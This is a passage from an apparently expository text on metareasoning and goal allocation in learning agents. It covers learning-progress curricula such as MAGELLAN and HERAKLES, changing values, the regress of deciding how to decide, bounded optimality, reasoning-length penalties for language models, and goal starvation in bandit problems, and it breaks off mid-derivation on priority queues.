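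Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to predict its own competence. Given the text of a goal $g$, an estimator $C_\theta(g)$ built on the same model predicts the probability that the agent will succeed. The estimator learns from the outcomes of recent attempts, and because it represents similar goals in similar ways, a success on one goal also raises its predictions for others like it. The system keeps the last 100 versions of the estimator. The newest gives the agent's present competence and the oldest its past competence, so the absolute learning progress on a goal is

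$$\widehat{\text{ALP}}_t(g) = \left|C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\right|,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the newest version's parameters and $\theta_{t-N}$ for the oldest's. The agent can calculate this even for a goal it has never tried.

The formula takes the absolute value so that the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. Suppose its estimated success rate has risen from 0.4 to 0.6 on one goal, fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 on a second, and stayed at 0.95 on a third. The scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0. When it uses the scores, the agent picks goals in proportion to them, so it practises the first 40% of the time and the second 60%. It makes all its choices at random at first, and the random share later falls to one in five.

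### The Little-Zoo experiment

Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text-based world in which an agent can pick up objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed plants to young herbivores, and feed grown herbivores to young carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with the set of objects present, which gives nearly 20 million goals. Most are impossible, often for reasons that aren't obvious. For example, the agent can't grow a lion without water, because it can't grow the plant it needs to raise a herbivore for the lion to eat.

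The agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, trained for 500,000 episodes on a sample of 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, tracking each goal's progress separately, and tracking progress within groups defined by experts. One of these groups contained all the impossible goals.

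MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories of possible goals. The method with expert groups learned faster because it could set the impossible goals aside at once. Gaven and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted the agent's success on goals outside the training set.

| Method | Average error in predicted success rate |
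|---|---|
| MAGELLAN | 0.11 |
| Progress tracked for each goal | 0.53 |
| Progress tracked in expert groups | 0.09 |

Tracking each goal separately did badly because it assumes the agent will fail at any goal it hasn't tried. MAGELLAN did worse on carnivores than its average suggests. It overestimated how well the agent's skills would carry over to them, with an error of 0.30.

In a further test, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones at ten points during training. If the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent kept learning roughly as well as with expert groups. But if the agent had just mastered plants and was making no progress on anything else, every MAGELLAN score was zero, so the agent had to find its next goal by random choice. The method with expert groups found one sooner.

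Random choice also limits the method in a larger space. Gaven and colleagues used a sample of goals partly because 92% of the full set is impossible, and random exploration of that set was too slow to find learnable goals within their computing budget. An agent that invents goals freely may face worse odds, because most sentences it could write as goals might be impossible or meaningless.

MAGELLAN therefore relaxes the assumption that a goal's prospects stay fixed, but it keeps two others. The first is that designers supply the goals, even when they replace one set with another. The second is that all goals share one scale and carry equal weight, because the designers measure overall performance as the average success rate across all goals. The agent estimates where practice will help most, but it doesn't judge whether growing a lion matters more than picking up a chair.

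### When learning progress is the wrong measure

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives three conditions that together make it optimal to practise the goal with the highest expected learning progress. All goals must be equally important, practising one must not immediately affect performance on another, and it must not change how much the agent can learn later. The first condition is easy to relax if the agent knows how important each goal is, since it can multiply expected progress by importance. The other two exclude much of what makes practice worthwhile. Learning to read, for example, is valuable mainly because of everything it lets the agent learn afterwards.

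Past progress is also a poor guide when the agent has never succeeded at a goal, because the goal shows no progress whether the first success is one attempt away or impossible. The same problem arises in the setup phase, where an agent that judges one hour at a time never starts.

Goals that build on one another make these problems worse. Growing a carnivore in Little-Zoo takes ten actions, and with eight choices at each step, there are about a billion possible sequences. If an agent had ten reliable skills and needed three of them in the right order, there would be a thousand possible sequences. Practicing simple goals can therefore make a previously hopeless goal easy.

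*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed to exploit this. A language model with 7 billion parameters chooses subgoals, and a much smaller network carries them out. When the two achieve a goal together, the small network trains on the whole sequence of actions until it can achieve the goal alone. The language model can then use that goal as a single step towards harder ones. The skills offered to the language model depend on an estimator of the small network's competence. Every goal has some minimum chance of being offered, because the agent can't improve a skill it never tries.

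The test used a version of Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-like game, with 17 goals ranging from walking to a tree to collecting a diamond. After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES scored 39.1 on a measure that rewards success at difficult goals, while the three other methods scored 27.6, 23.6 and 7.8. The other methods were ahead early on but stalled after the easy goals. Once HERAKLES began to master making a wooden pickaxe, at around 150,000 steps, it also began to master collecting stone and placing a furnace, which both depend on the pickaxe. By the end, one of the other methods succeeded at making the pickaxe 75% of the time, compared with 47% for HERAKLES, so progress on that goal alone would have been a poor guide to which method was learning more.

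All the methods in this test used MAGELLAN to choose goals, and Carta and colleagues supplied the goals in advance. The experiment shows how an agent can keep harder goals within reach, but not how it should decide which skills are worth learning for goals it doesn't have yet.

Pappalardo and colleagues address part of this question with a list of 256 goals in Craftax, a more demanding relative of Crafter. Before training, they ask a language model which goals would help with which others, and which skills the agent would need before it could usefully practise each goal. They add these judgements to learning progress. In one set of tests, only one target goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, the agent's average success rate was as follows:

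| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

An agent that practised only the target never succeeded at any of these. The successful agent practised collecting smaller amounts of wood on the way to 64 pieces, although the smaller amounts had no value of their own. The advantage was smaller when all 256 goals counted equally. An agent that could reuse learned skills as single steps reached an average success rate of 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone. For an agent without this ability, the two methods ended with about the same success rate.

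The value of an hour's practice therefore depends on the agent's other goals, even when the agent has computation to spare. A fixed price per hour let the agent decide on compatible goals one at a time because work on one did not change the performance profiles of the others. If practice carries over, a new goal can raise the value of an old one. For example, someone who takes up astronomy has a new reason to study mathematics. Pappalardo and colleagues' method collects a language model's judgements once, for a fixed list, and would have to collect new ones whenever the list grew.

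### Whose values should count?

The MAGELLAN agent stops practising a goal once it has mastered it, but success at that goal still counts for as much as before. People sometimes change more deeply and come to care about different things. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that such changes can be gradual or abrupt, and can come from within or from outside. If an agent's values will change, it has to decide whether to judge the value of an hour of thought by its current values or its future ones.

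The philosopher L. A. Paul coined the term "personally transformative" for experiences that change a person's values. Richard Pettigrew's main example in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* is the decision whether to become a parent. Someone who now prefers to remain child-free may expect that, if they had a child, they would be glad they did.

Suppose an agent has one hour to spend on goal C or goal D. It now values C at 6 and D at 4. If it works on C, its values will stay the same. If it works on D, it will come to value D at 9 and C at 3. By its present values, it should choose C. But it will later think it chose correctly either way, so it can't decide by asking which choice it would regret.

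In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person whose values change should choose as a group would, by taking a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. He rejects three alternatives. The first is to deny that a person's basic values really change. This explains many cases, such as someone who loses interest in a skill after finding out that it is useless, but not all of them. The second is to judge each set of values by a higher-order set, and the third is to suppose that there is one true set of values.

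If the agent gives its later self a weight of $w$ and its present self the rest, C is worth 6 to both selves, while D is worth

$$4(1-w) + 9w = 4 + 5w.$$

The agent should choose D if the weight $w$ is more than 0.4, but the numbers for C and D don't determine $w$.

Counting later values also gives the agent a reason to acquire values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose it could take up counting paving stones, which it now considers worthless but would come to value at 100. Even if the later self's values get a weight of only 0.1, counting stones is worth 10, more than either C or D. The agent could ignore values that its own choice would create, but then it would also have to ignore the parent's love for the child. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices by slightly changing how options appear. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because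 it changed what they value.

The average also requires a common scale for the different selves, which raises the problem of exchange rates between goals again. Paul objects that people can't know what a transformative experience will be like until they have had it, so they may be unable to put a number on their later values.

The simplest alternative is to give later values no weight. Even then, the agent can't ignore them, because they will determine what it does later. Suppose a project takes four hours and is worth 20 when finished, while other work yields 4 an hour. By its present values, the agent should do the project, since four hours of other work would yield only 16. But if after two hours it will value the finished project at only 5, it will switch to other work, which yields 8 in the remaining two hours, and the first two hours will have yielded nothing. Unless it can commit itself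 to finishing, an agent that cares only about its present values shouldn't start the project.

This reasoning requires forecasting what the agent will come to value. An agent can treat its values as part of the state if it can list the goals it might adopt and how each would change it. An open-ended agent often can't make that list, because in ten years it may value things it has not yet thought of.

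## Who decides how long to spend on deciding?

When the agent divided four hours between goals A and B, finding the best split took no time. Suppose instead that it takes an hour. The agent then has three hours left to divide, and gains 8 + 6 + 4 = 18. If it had skipped the calculation and guessed three hours for A and one for B, it would have gained 20. But working out beforehand whether to calculate or guess would also have taken time.

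### The regress

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a decision about how much to save for retirement. At first, the saver's options are just amounts of money. But she can think before choosing an amount, so her options should also include ways of deciding, such as copying a colleague or building a spreadsheet. She can also think about which of these to use, so her options should include ways of choosing a way to decide. Each new set of options leaves out the ways she could choose among them, which should then be added too.

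*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the regress for an agent that wants to maximise a utility $U$. The agent notices that finding the maximum uses resources worth $C$, so it tries to maximise $U - C$ instead. Finding that maximum uses further resources worth $C'$, so it should maximise $U - C - C'$, and so on without end.

In practice, every level of deciding takes time. Suppose the agent has ten hours of work to do, needs an hour to decide how to do it, needs six minutes to decide how to spend that hour, and so on, with each level taking a tenth as long as the one below. Even with infinitely many levels, the work and the deciding would together take only about 11 hours and 7 minutes. But if each level takes as long as the one below, the total has no limit. Thorstad expects the effort of solving each problem to rise rapidly with its level, while the benefits soon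 shrink.

A philosophical problem also remains, even if the higher levels take little computation. Each decision depends on the one above it, and there is no highest one, so the agent could never begin. Yet people do begin. Hanti Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, treats the problem as one of explaining what makes it rational to stop at some finite point. An agent may stop because it runs out of time or because its designer gave it only two levels, but neither fact shows that it stopped at the right point.

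### When metareasoning costs more than planning

Conitzer and Sandholm warn that metareasoning is impractical for controlling reasoning if it is itself too complex, and even dividing time among known performance profiles is NP-complete. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) studies when to stop planning and act. In one example, a Mars rover is planning as a sandstorm approaches. More planning improves its choice of action but uses power and leaves less time before the storm arrives. At each moment, the rover can run one more step of its planning program or take the action the program currently recommends.

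Choosing how long to spend on deciding is a Markov decision process whose states combine the state of the world with the state of the program. If the world has 50 possible states and the program passes through 1,000 before it finishes, the combined problem has 50,000 states. Lin and colleagues prove that solving it is at most polynomially harder than planning, so the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the time the program takes to finish.

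The method in the proof starts by running the planning program to the end and recording every state it passes through. By then the rover has its plan and no longer needs to know when to stop planning. Lin and colleagues don't show that every method must work this way, but they can't rule it out without further assumptions about the program. The rover must also know in advance what each step of planning will do, or learn it, which is harder still. Because optimal metareasoning takes appreciably longer than planning, the rover has to decide how to divide its time between the two, which is the next level of the regress.

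Lin and colleagues therefore use an approximation. Their planner keeps upper and lower bounds on the cost of the best plan. They use these bounds to estimate what one more step of planning would gain, following the one-step rule, which treats each step as the last. The rover repeats the estimate at every step, so it can still keep planning. In their experiments, the approximation did best on problems where metareasoning could help most.

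### The ideal share for metareasoning

If the agent knows how much metareasoning speeds up its work, it can calculate how much to do. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the total time into three parts,

$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm},$$

where $t_e$ is the time spent solving the problem, $t_m$ the time spent planning how to solve it, and $t_{mm}$ the time spent deciding how to divide the rest.

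In one of their models, the value of the solution is $1 - e^{-k t_e}$, where $k$ is the rate of improvement. Suppose the agent wants 90% of the full value as soon as possible. If $k$ is 0.1 per second, this takes $\ln 10 / 0.1$, or about 23 seconds. If each second of planning raises $k$ by $l$, and $t_{mm}$ is negligible, the total becomes

$$t_m + \frac{\ln 10}{0.1 + l\,t_m}.$$

When $l$ is 0.05, the agent does best to plan for 4.8 seconds and work for 6.8, a total of 11.6 seconds. Planning takes about 41% of that time and halves the total. When $l$ is 0.004, planning never saves as much time as it takes, so the agent does best not to plan at all.

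The agent therefore has to know $k$ and $l$ before it starts. If it plans for 4.8 seconds because it expects $l$ to be 0.05, and $l$ is really 0.004, it finishes in 24.1 seconds instead of 23. If it doesn't plan because it expects $l$ to be 0.004, and $l$ is really 0.05, it takes 23 seconds instead of 11.6. Planning briefly is a good gamble here, but the agent can see this only because it knows which values $l$ might have.

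If the agent can choose how good a solution to aim for, it also needs to know how much value it loses by delaying. In one of Horvitz and Breese's examples without planning, doubling that loss cuts the ideal working time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23 and the net value from 0.23 to 0.02.

Horvitz and Breese stop the regress by treating $t_{mm}$ as a small constant, 0.01 seconds in their example. The agent only has to put numbers into a formula that Horvitz and Breese have already solved. To value planning over an agent's lifetime, they also assume a probability distribution over the problems it will meet, each with its own difficulty and loss from delay. An agent that has just invented a goal may not know any of these numbers.

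Metareasoning also uses compute in agents built on language models. *Thinking Before Thinking* counts the model calls that direct the work against the same budget as the calls that do it. In each round, the controlling process assesses progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and assigns the chosen work. On ProgramBench, a test of reconstructing programs, this method raised GPT-5.5's average test-pass rate from 63.7% under direct control to 71.5%, with up to 1,200 calls per problem. The advantage grew with larger budgets, but with small ones the overhead could make results worse.

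### A ceiling on computation

An agent can put a rough limit on its thinking without solving the whole meta-level problem, because no amount of thinking is worth more than complete knowledge. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would expect to do if it learned the true value of every option before choosing. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most this value divided by the cost $c$ of each computation:

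$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i U_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i\right).$$

Here $U_i$ is the true value of option $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the agent's current estimate of it. Suppose the agent expects 0.6 if it acts now and would expect 0.9 with perfect information. Perfect information is then worth 0.3, so if each computation subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff, the best policy performs at most 30 computations on average. A policy that averaged more would lose more than 0.3 to gain at most 0.3, which is worse than acting immediately.

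The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues give an example in which one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time. A simulated success of the second option cancels a simulated failure, so the evidence can keep returning to even. If each simulation uses few enough resources, the agent should continue whenever it does. Longer runs are exponentially rarer, but no fixed number of simulations is always enough.

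Hay and colleagues assume that values lie between 0 and 1. Without a limit on values, the ceiling on the average number of computations can rise indefinitely or disappear. The table gives the approximate ceiling for an agent that will pursue only one of several goals, knows nothing yet about any particular one, and loses 0.01 in value with each computation. The last two rows use the heavy-tailed pools described earlier, in which the probability that a goal is worth more than $x$ is $x^{-a}$.

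| Values of the goals | 10 goals | 100 goals | 10,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Heavy tail, $a = 2$ | 368 | 1,575 | 17,500 |
| Heavy tail, $a = 1$ | none | none | none |

When values range from 0 to 1, adding goals to the list hardly matters. When $a$ is 2, the bound is finite for any given list but keeps rising as the agent thinks of more goals. When $a$ is 1, perfect information is infinitely valuable once the agent has two such goals to choose between, so the bound gives it no reason to stop.

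The bound also omits the meta-level work of finding the best policy, since it counts only the computations that policy performs.

### What makes it rational to stop?

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) tries to show that the regress is harmless for anyone modelling an agent with limited reasoning. He considers someone who can take either $100 or a prize that depends on a 500-digit number. The prize is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, so a model should treat the prize as uncertain from her point of view. The model should also include her ways of finding out, such as running a test on a computer. She may not know how well these would work, so it should include ways of learning about that too, such as buying a book of algorithms.

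Lipman asks whether this expansion ever reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving her uncertainty about those same options. Including every finite level is not enough in general, because a procedure that uses one computation from each level belongs to none of them. But Lipman proves that if the expansion continues past the finite levels, it eventually reaches a fixed point, as long as there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Lipman can then model her as taking whichever option looks best to her, because the set already includes any further thinking she could do first.

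In this account the theorist goes through the levels, and the person choosing a prize doesn't have to. But Lipman acknowledges that the proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and that it takes the chooser's perceptions as given, however inaccurate. So we can consistently describe a limited thinker as choosing the procedure she considers best, but the result doesn't help her decide whether to test the number. Thorstad objects that a limit beyond infinitely many levels has little to do with the problems limited agents face.

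Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser also analysed the regress in 1988, using an approach Lipman calls quite different from his own. In later work, Mongin looked for a level above which further deliberation always leads to the same action. If such a level exists, the agent can stop there and take that action. But Thorstad points out that in Mongin's result a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating recommends the same action whatever the world is like. A saver who puts away the same amount at every interest rate meets this condition, but only because she ignores the evidence.

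Others accept a less than optimal choice at the highest level of deliberation. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) takes this position and questions whether "optimal" means anything when an analysis can always go further. The social theorist Jon Elster proposed that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and settle for a good enough option. Thorstad replies that the agent then needs a standard for what is good enough and an order in which to examine its options. It can deliberate about both, so the regress continues.

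Thorstad judges each level separately. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad argues that their answer and the quick reasoning behind it are irrational, even if they were rational not to check it, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort. On this view, the saver faces several problems at once, each with its own best answer, and the best answer at the twelfth level may be not to think. She may not face the higher levels, because people may be unable to respond to reasons at those levels.

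Judging each level of decision separately allows us to criticise a choice without reopening every decision that led to it. But it doesn't settle how an agent should divide its time among the levels, and an hour spent choosing a method can't be spent using it. An agent that can rewrite its own procedures may also have real options at more levels than a person does.

Hanti Lin connects his solution with Bayesian theory and with the theory of adaptive rationality, in which the standard for a way of deciding is how well it suits its environment. If stopping is rational because a way of deciding suits its environment, it may no longer be rational when the environment changes.

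The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described a version of the regress in 1949, concluded that an agent can act intelligently without first considering how to. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, turns this idea into a design. The agent runs a check that takes little computation to determine whether to think or act. If the result is to think, the agent takes up a question, which may be about how to think, and then runs the check again. It can go up any number of levels because the check works like a reflex and needs no deliberation. In Icard's simulations, an agent that used a simple rule of this kind to choose how many samples to draw, based on the importance of the problem and the resources each sample used, did better than any agent that always drew the same number.

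Icard's design explains how an agent can stop deliberating, but whether it stops at a good point depends on how well the check suits the agent's problems. Icard notes that such rules don't transfer. One program he describes chooses among three sorting methods according to the length of the list and runs faster than any of the three alone, but its rule is of no use for any other choice.

### Choosing the program in advance

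Designers can settle how much an agent will deliberate before it starts running. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that trying to optimise each deliberation is seldom useful, because the meta-level problem is often harder than the object-level one. They propose choosing the best program instead:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the value that program $l$ achieves on that machine in environment $E$. An agent that runs the best such program is bounded-optimal. Deciding how to decide slows the program down, so $V$ already accounts for the time it takes. The agent doesn't have to justify each deliberation separately, since the program only has to do well overall.

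Someone still has to find the program and decide how long to look for it, but the search time is spread over every later use. If the search takes 1,000 hours and the program saves six minutes per decision, it takes 10,000 decisions to recover the search time. Russell and Subramanian also construct programs that satisfy a weaker form of optimality under any deadlines. The designer of such a program needs to know what tasks the agent will face, but doesn't need to know the time pressure in advance.

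A learned policy for choosing computations can take very little computation to run. The improvement from an optimal sequence of computations lies between the improvement from a single computation and the value of perfect information. Callaway and colleagues' program therefore scores each computation by a weighted average of measures of these two kinds, minus a weighted penalty for computing, and learns the weights by trying different ones on simulated problems. When choosing among two to five options, the learned policy scored 0.6535 on average, while the best possible policy scored 0.6596. The one-step rule scored 0.60, and always computing for as long as possible scored 0.20.

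Callaway and colleagues also tested the policy on the tornado problem, where an official has 24 hours to simulate the effects on 10 or 30 cities. Choosing which simulation to run next took one to three milliseconds, while a simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even with a much more cautious estimate of 3.6 seconds per choice, metareasoning took no longer than one simulation. The assumption that deciding how to divide time takes almost no time can therefore be nearly true.

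These figures exclude training, which happened beforehand. Callaway and colleagues expect the method to be most useful when the agent faces the same metareasoning problem many times and its object-level computations use a lot of resources. They also assume the agent has an exact model of its own computations.

### Teaching language models when to stop

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, build a policy of this kind into the language model itself. During training, the model writes four chains of reasoning for each question. The score of a chain $z$ is

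$$\log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer, $\pi$ the probability that the model gives to that answer, $\ell(z)$ the length of the chain in tokens, and $\gamma$ the penalty per token. The researchers train the model on the chains that score above the average for their question, and repeat the process five times.

They sorted test questions by whether the original model could answer them without reasoning. After training on 4,096 questions, the smaller of two models used an average of 72 tokens on questions it could already answer without reasoning and 145 on the rest. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model used nearly the same number on both groups, 221 and 222 respectively.

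De Sabbata and colleagues then tried 10,000 questions from a test not used in training. Their models used 28% to 36% fewer tokens than models trained the usual way, without a penalty for length. On a rescaled measure of accuracy, the smaller model scored 29.5 with the penalty instead of 27.0 without it, while the larger one scored 36.4 instead of 40.2, with margins of error that just overlap. The saving carried over to new questions, but it's less clear that the larger model's accuracy did. De Sabbata and colleagues have not tested the method on agents that act for themselves, where the penalty would also have to cover tool use.

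Later work examines when reasoning should end. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) cuts off models' reasoning at various lengths and finds that a model stopped too early writes a longer answer to compensate, which offsets some of the reduction in length. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models do implicitly know when to stop, but that the usual sampling methods hide this.

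An agent with several goals has to know both when to stop on one question and what the time would be worth elsewhere. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) finds that reasoning models fail to ration computation across questions.

### When the goals keep changing

A policy learned in advance can go wrong when the agent's circumstances change. In Callaway and colleagues' prediction task, the formula that best matched the true value of computation relied mostly on the value of perfect information when the penalty per computation was 0.001, and not at all when it was 0.1. An agent that learned its weights at one penalty would therefore misjudge computations at another, and new goals can raise the penalty. Not every change has this effect, since the weights in the tornado problem depended little on the number of cities or simulations.

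A policy can also prevent the agent from discovering that the policy is wrong. Suppose an agent has worked only on goals with diminishing returns, and has learned to drop any goal on which it gained nothing in the last hour. If it then takes up goals that need two hours of setup, it drops each one after an hour and never sees what a third hour would have gained, so it gets no evidence against the rule.

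One reply is that the agent can keep updating its policy. If it ignores its rule on one goal in twenty and works for three hours anyway, it will find out about the setup phase. Whether this saves time overall depends on how many goals of the new kind follow. Suppose the agent needs 100 hours of trial and error to learn a good policy for a new kind of goal, and the policy then saves half an hour per goal. The agent comes out ahead if more than 200 such goals follow. If it moves on to another kind after 50, it will have recovered only 25 of the 100 hours it used to learn the policy.

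An agent can handle a changing distribution of goals if what it learns on one kind of goal carries over to the next. This requires a stable relationship between the features of a goal that the agent can observe and what further thought will achieve. A policy with only a few weights has little to relearn. When choosing among options, Callaway and colleagues' program usually found near-optimal weights in fewer than ten rounds of 1,000 simulated problems each. But an agent can simulate problems only if it has a model of them, and it may have no idea what perfect information about a newly invented goal would be worth. MAGELLAN kept updating its estimates when researchers replaced its goals, but it had to search at random when it was making no progress on similar goals.

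A general-purpose language model might not need training on each kind of goal. The controller in *Thinking Before Thinking* weighs its next steps by reasoning about them in words, without a trained estimator, and the same design helped with mathematical proofs, abstract puzzles and programming. This is good evidence that one policy can cover very different tasks. But each task had a fixed goal and a way to score the result. An open-ended agent may have to judge how much thought a goal deserves before it knows what would count as success.

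Continual learning also brings back the regress, because the agent has to decide how often to ignore its current rule and how quickly to discount old experience. It could learn policies for these decisions too, but at some level it has to rely on a setting it didn't choose by deliberating. A designer can cap the share of time the agent spends on everything above the object level. With a cap of 5%, at least 95% of the time goes to the goals themselves, but the agent may still use a rule it learned from goals it no longer has to divide that time.

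## When does one goal starve the others?

A cap on deliberation leaves the rest of an agent's time for its goals, but one goal can still take all of that time. A goal starves if it gets no further computation, or too little to ever make progress, because other goals always come first.

A goal starves if its turn never comes, whereas a goal that waits a month and then gets computing time loses only what the delay cost it. An observer can't tell the two cases apart during the wait, so they must judge from the agent's rule and the goals it expects whether the neglected goal's turn will ever come.

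Starving a goal can also be the right decision. If an hour of thought gains 4 units of value when spent on other goals and at most 2 on this one, this one should get no time. Starvation is justified unless some other use of the agent's time would do better by the agent's own values. But an agent can reason faultlessly from its evidence and still starve the goal that would have served it best.

### Returns that begin after a threshold

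In Conitzer and Sandholm's newspaper example, five hours of computing save at most 2.5, with the time split between the first two cities. Six hours save 4 if they all go to the third city. Adding one hour therefore shifts the best allocation entirely from the first two cities to the third.

Both divisions are the best available, so the starvation is justified each time. The third city's first five hours can save at most 2.5 in total, or the company would have spent its five hours there, so the sixth hour must save at least 1.5. A company that learns of the sixth hour only after spending the first five elsewhere no longer has enough hours for the third city, so that city loses out.

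An agent that judges each hour separately will mistakenly never start a goal that has a setup phase, even if it has no other goals, so a long list of goals doesn't cause the mistake. A long list only removes the idle hours in which the agent might have tried the goal anyway.

An agent that divides its time too finely can starve all its goals. Suppose it works eight hours a day, splits them equally among its goals, and needs an hour on each goal every day to pick up where it left off. It gets four productive hours a day with four goals and none with eight. If it gave each goal a whole day in turn, it would get seven productive hours a day, so starving the goals is a mistake. Under equal sharing, any fixed setup time eventually uses up every goal's share as the list of goals grows.

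If the agent values blocks of hours correctly and its list of goals is fixed, a worthwhile goal with a threshold usually gets its block once the better goals are finished. If better goals keep arriving, it may never get one, but then the agent is right to neglect it.

### Good goals abandoned too soon

In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn only by trying prices. This problem is often equivalent to a two-armed bandit problem. Because each experiment has an opportunity cost, the best policy may never reveal the best price, as Loginova and Taylor explain in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (2006). This is called incomplete learning, and Brezzi and Lai extended the result to a much wider class of discounted bandit problems in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000).

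Suppose an agent has a familiar goal on which each hour's attempt succeeds half the time. It also has a new goal whose success rate is equally likely to be 3/4 (good) or 1/4 (poor). All successes are worth the same. Each success on the new goal triples the odds that it is good, and each failure divides them by three. Once failures outnumber successes by two, the new goal has a 1/10 chance of being good, and the next attempt has a 30% chance of success. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should then return to the familiar goal.

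But a good goal can start badly. Let $q$ be the probability that a good goal's failures ever outnumber its successes by one. Either the first attempt fails, or it succeeds and the goal must then lose two places, so

$$q = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}q^2.$$

The solution is $q = 1/3$, so the probability of ever falling two behind is $q^2 = 1/9$, and the agent abandons one good goal in nine.

| Discount factor | Lead of failures over successes at which the agent gives up | Chance of abandoning a good goal |
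|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1 in 81 |
| 0.999 | 6 | 1 in 729 |

Once the agent returns to the familiar goal, it gets no more evidence about the new one, so its beliefs stay the same and it makes the same choice every hour. The evidence it has justifies starving the new goal, so it never discovers or corrects the mistake. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives the same explanation for any rule that depends only on the agent's current beliefs.

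Patience helps because a patient agent has more to gain from a long trial. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that incomplete learning depends on discounting, and cites Frank Kelly's 1981 proof that an index rule for the undiscounted case learns completely. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), Fudenberg and He prove that an optimal agent's average loss shrinks to zero as it becomes more patient, whatever the truth is. Their proof assumes finitely many actions and an initial belief that spreads probability widely enough.

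They also show what can happen without that condition on beliefs. Suppose arms A and B can each give a reward of 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent puts 90% of its probability on one possibility, in which A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 0, and spreads the other 10% evenly over all possibilities. In fact, A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 1. If A ever gave anything but 1/2, the agent could rule out its favored possibility without risking an hour on B, so it keeps choosing A and waits for that to happen. But that never happens, and each reward of 1/2 makes the agent more confident that B is worthless. However patient the agent is, the best policy for its beliefs never tries B.

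In that example, evidence about one arm discourages the agent from trying another, but such evidence can also prevent starvation. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis) studies arms whose average rewards all depend on a single unknown number. Trying any arm then reveals something about all the others, and an optimal agent is certain to settle on the best one eventually. If one arm's reward doesn't depend on the unknown number, the agent can get stuck on that arm, just as it can get stuck on a familiar goal.

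Incomplete learning can occur with only two arms, so it doesn't require an unbounded set of goals. Banks and Sundaram (1992) prove in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits* that whenever an optimal policy picks an arm, that arm has some chance of remaining an optimal choice forever. Their result covers both finite and infinite collections of independent arms.

An endless supply of goals can even correct the mistake. Suppose the agent has no familiar goal, but can always replace its current goal, without penalty, with a new one from the same pool of good and poor goals. It should switch as soon as the current goal's failures outnumber its successes, because a new goal then has better prospects. This eventually happens to every poor goal but to only a third of the good ones. The agent therefore tries three goals on average, including the one it keeps, which is certain to be good. The rest of the pool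 starves, including infinitely many good goals, but none of them would have served the agent better.

This works because half the pool is good and switching carries no penalty. If good goals are rare or hard to find, abandoning one does more harm. Fudenberg and He's guarantee doesn't cover an agent with infinitely many possible goals, and such an agent can't try every goal even once.

### Urgent goals that never stop arriving

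Many schedulers always take the most urgent job next. Let $a$ be the share of the agent's time that urgent goals demand, and $b$ the share that all other goals demand. In *Priority queues*, Virtamo derives the average wait for each kind of goal, assuming that goals arrive at random at steady average rates and that the agent finishes each job before starting another.

A new urgent goal waits for the agent to finish its current job, which takes $R$ on average, and then for the urgent goals already in the queue. If the average wait is $W_1$, those goals represent $aW_1$ hours of work, so $W_1 = R + aW_1$, or $R/(1-a)$. A less urgent goal has to wait for the current job, the urgent goals in the queue and the less urgent goals ahead of it. It must also wait for every urgent goal that arrives in the meantime, which adds $aW_2$. Its average wait is therefore

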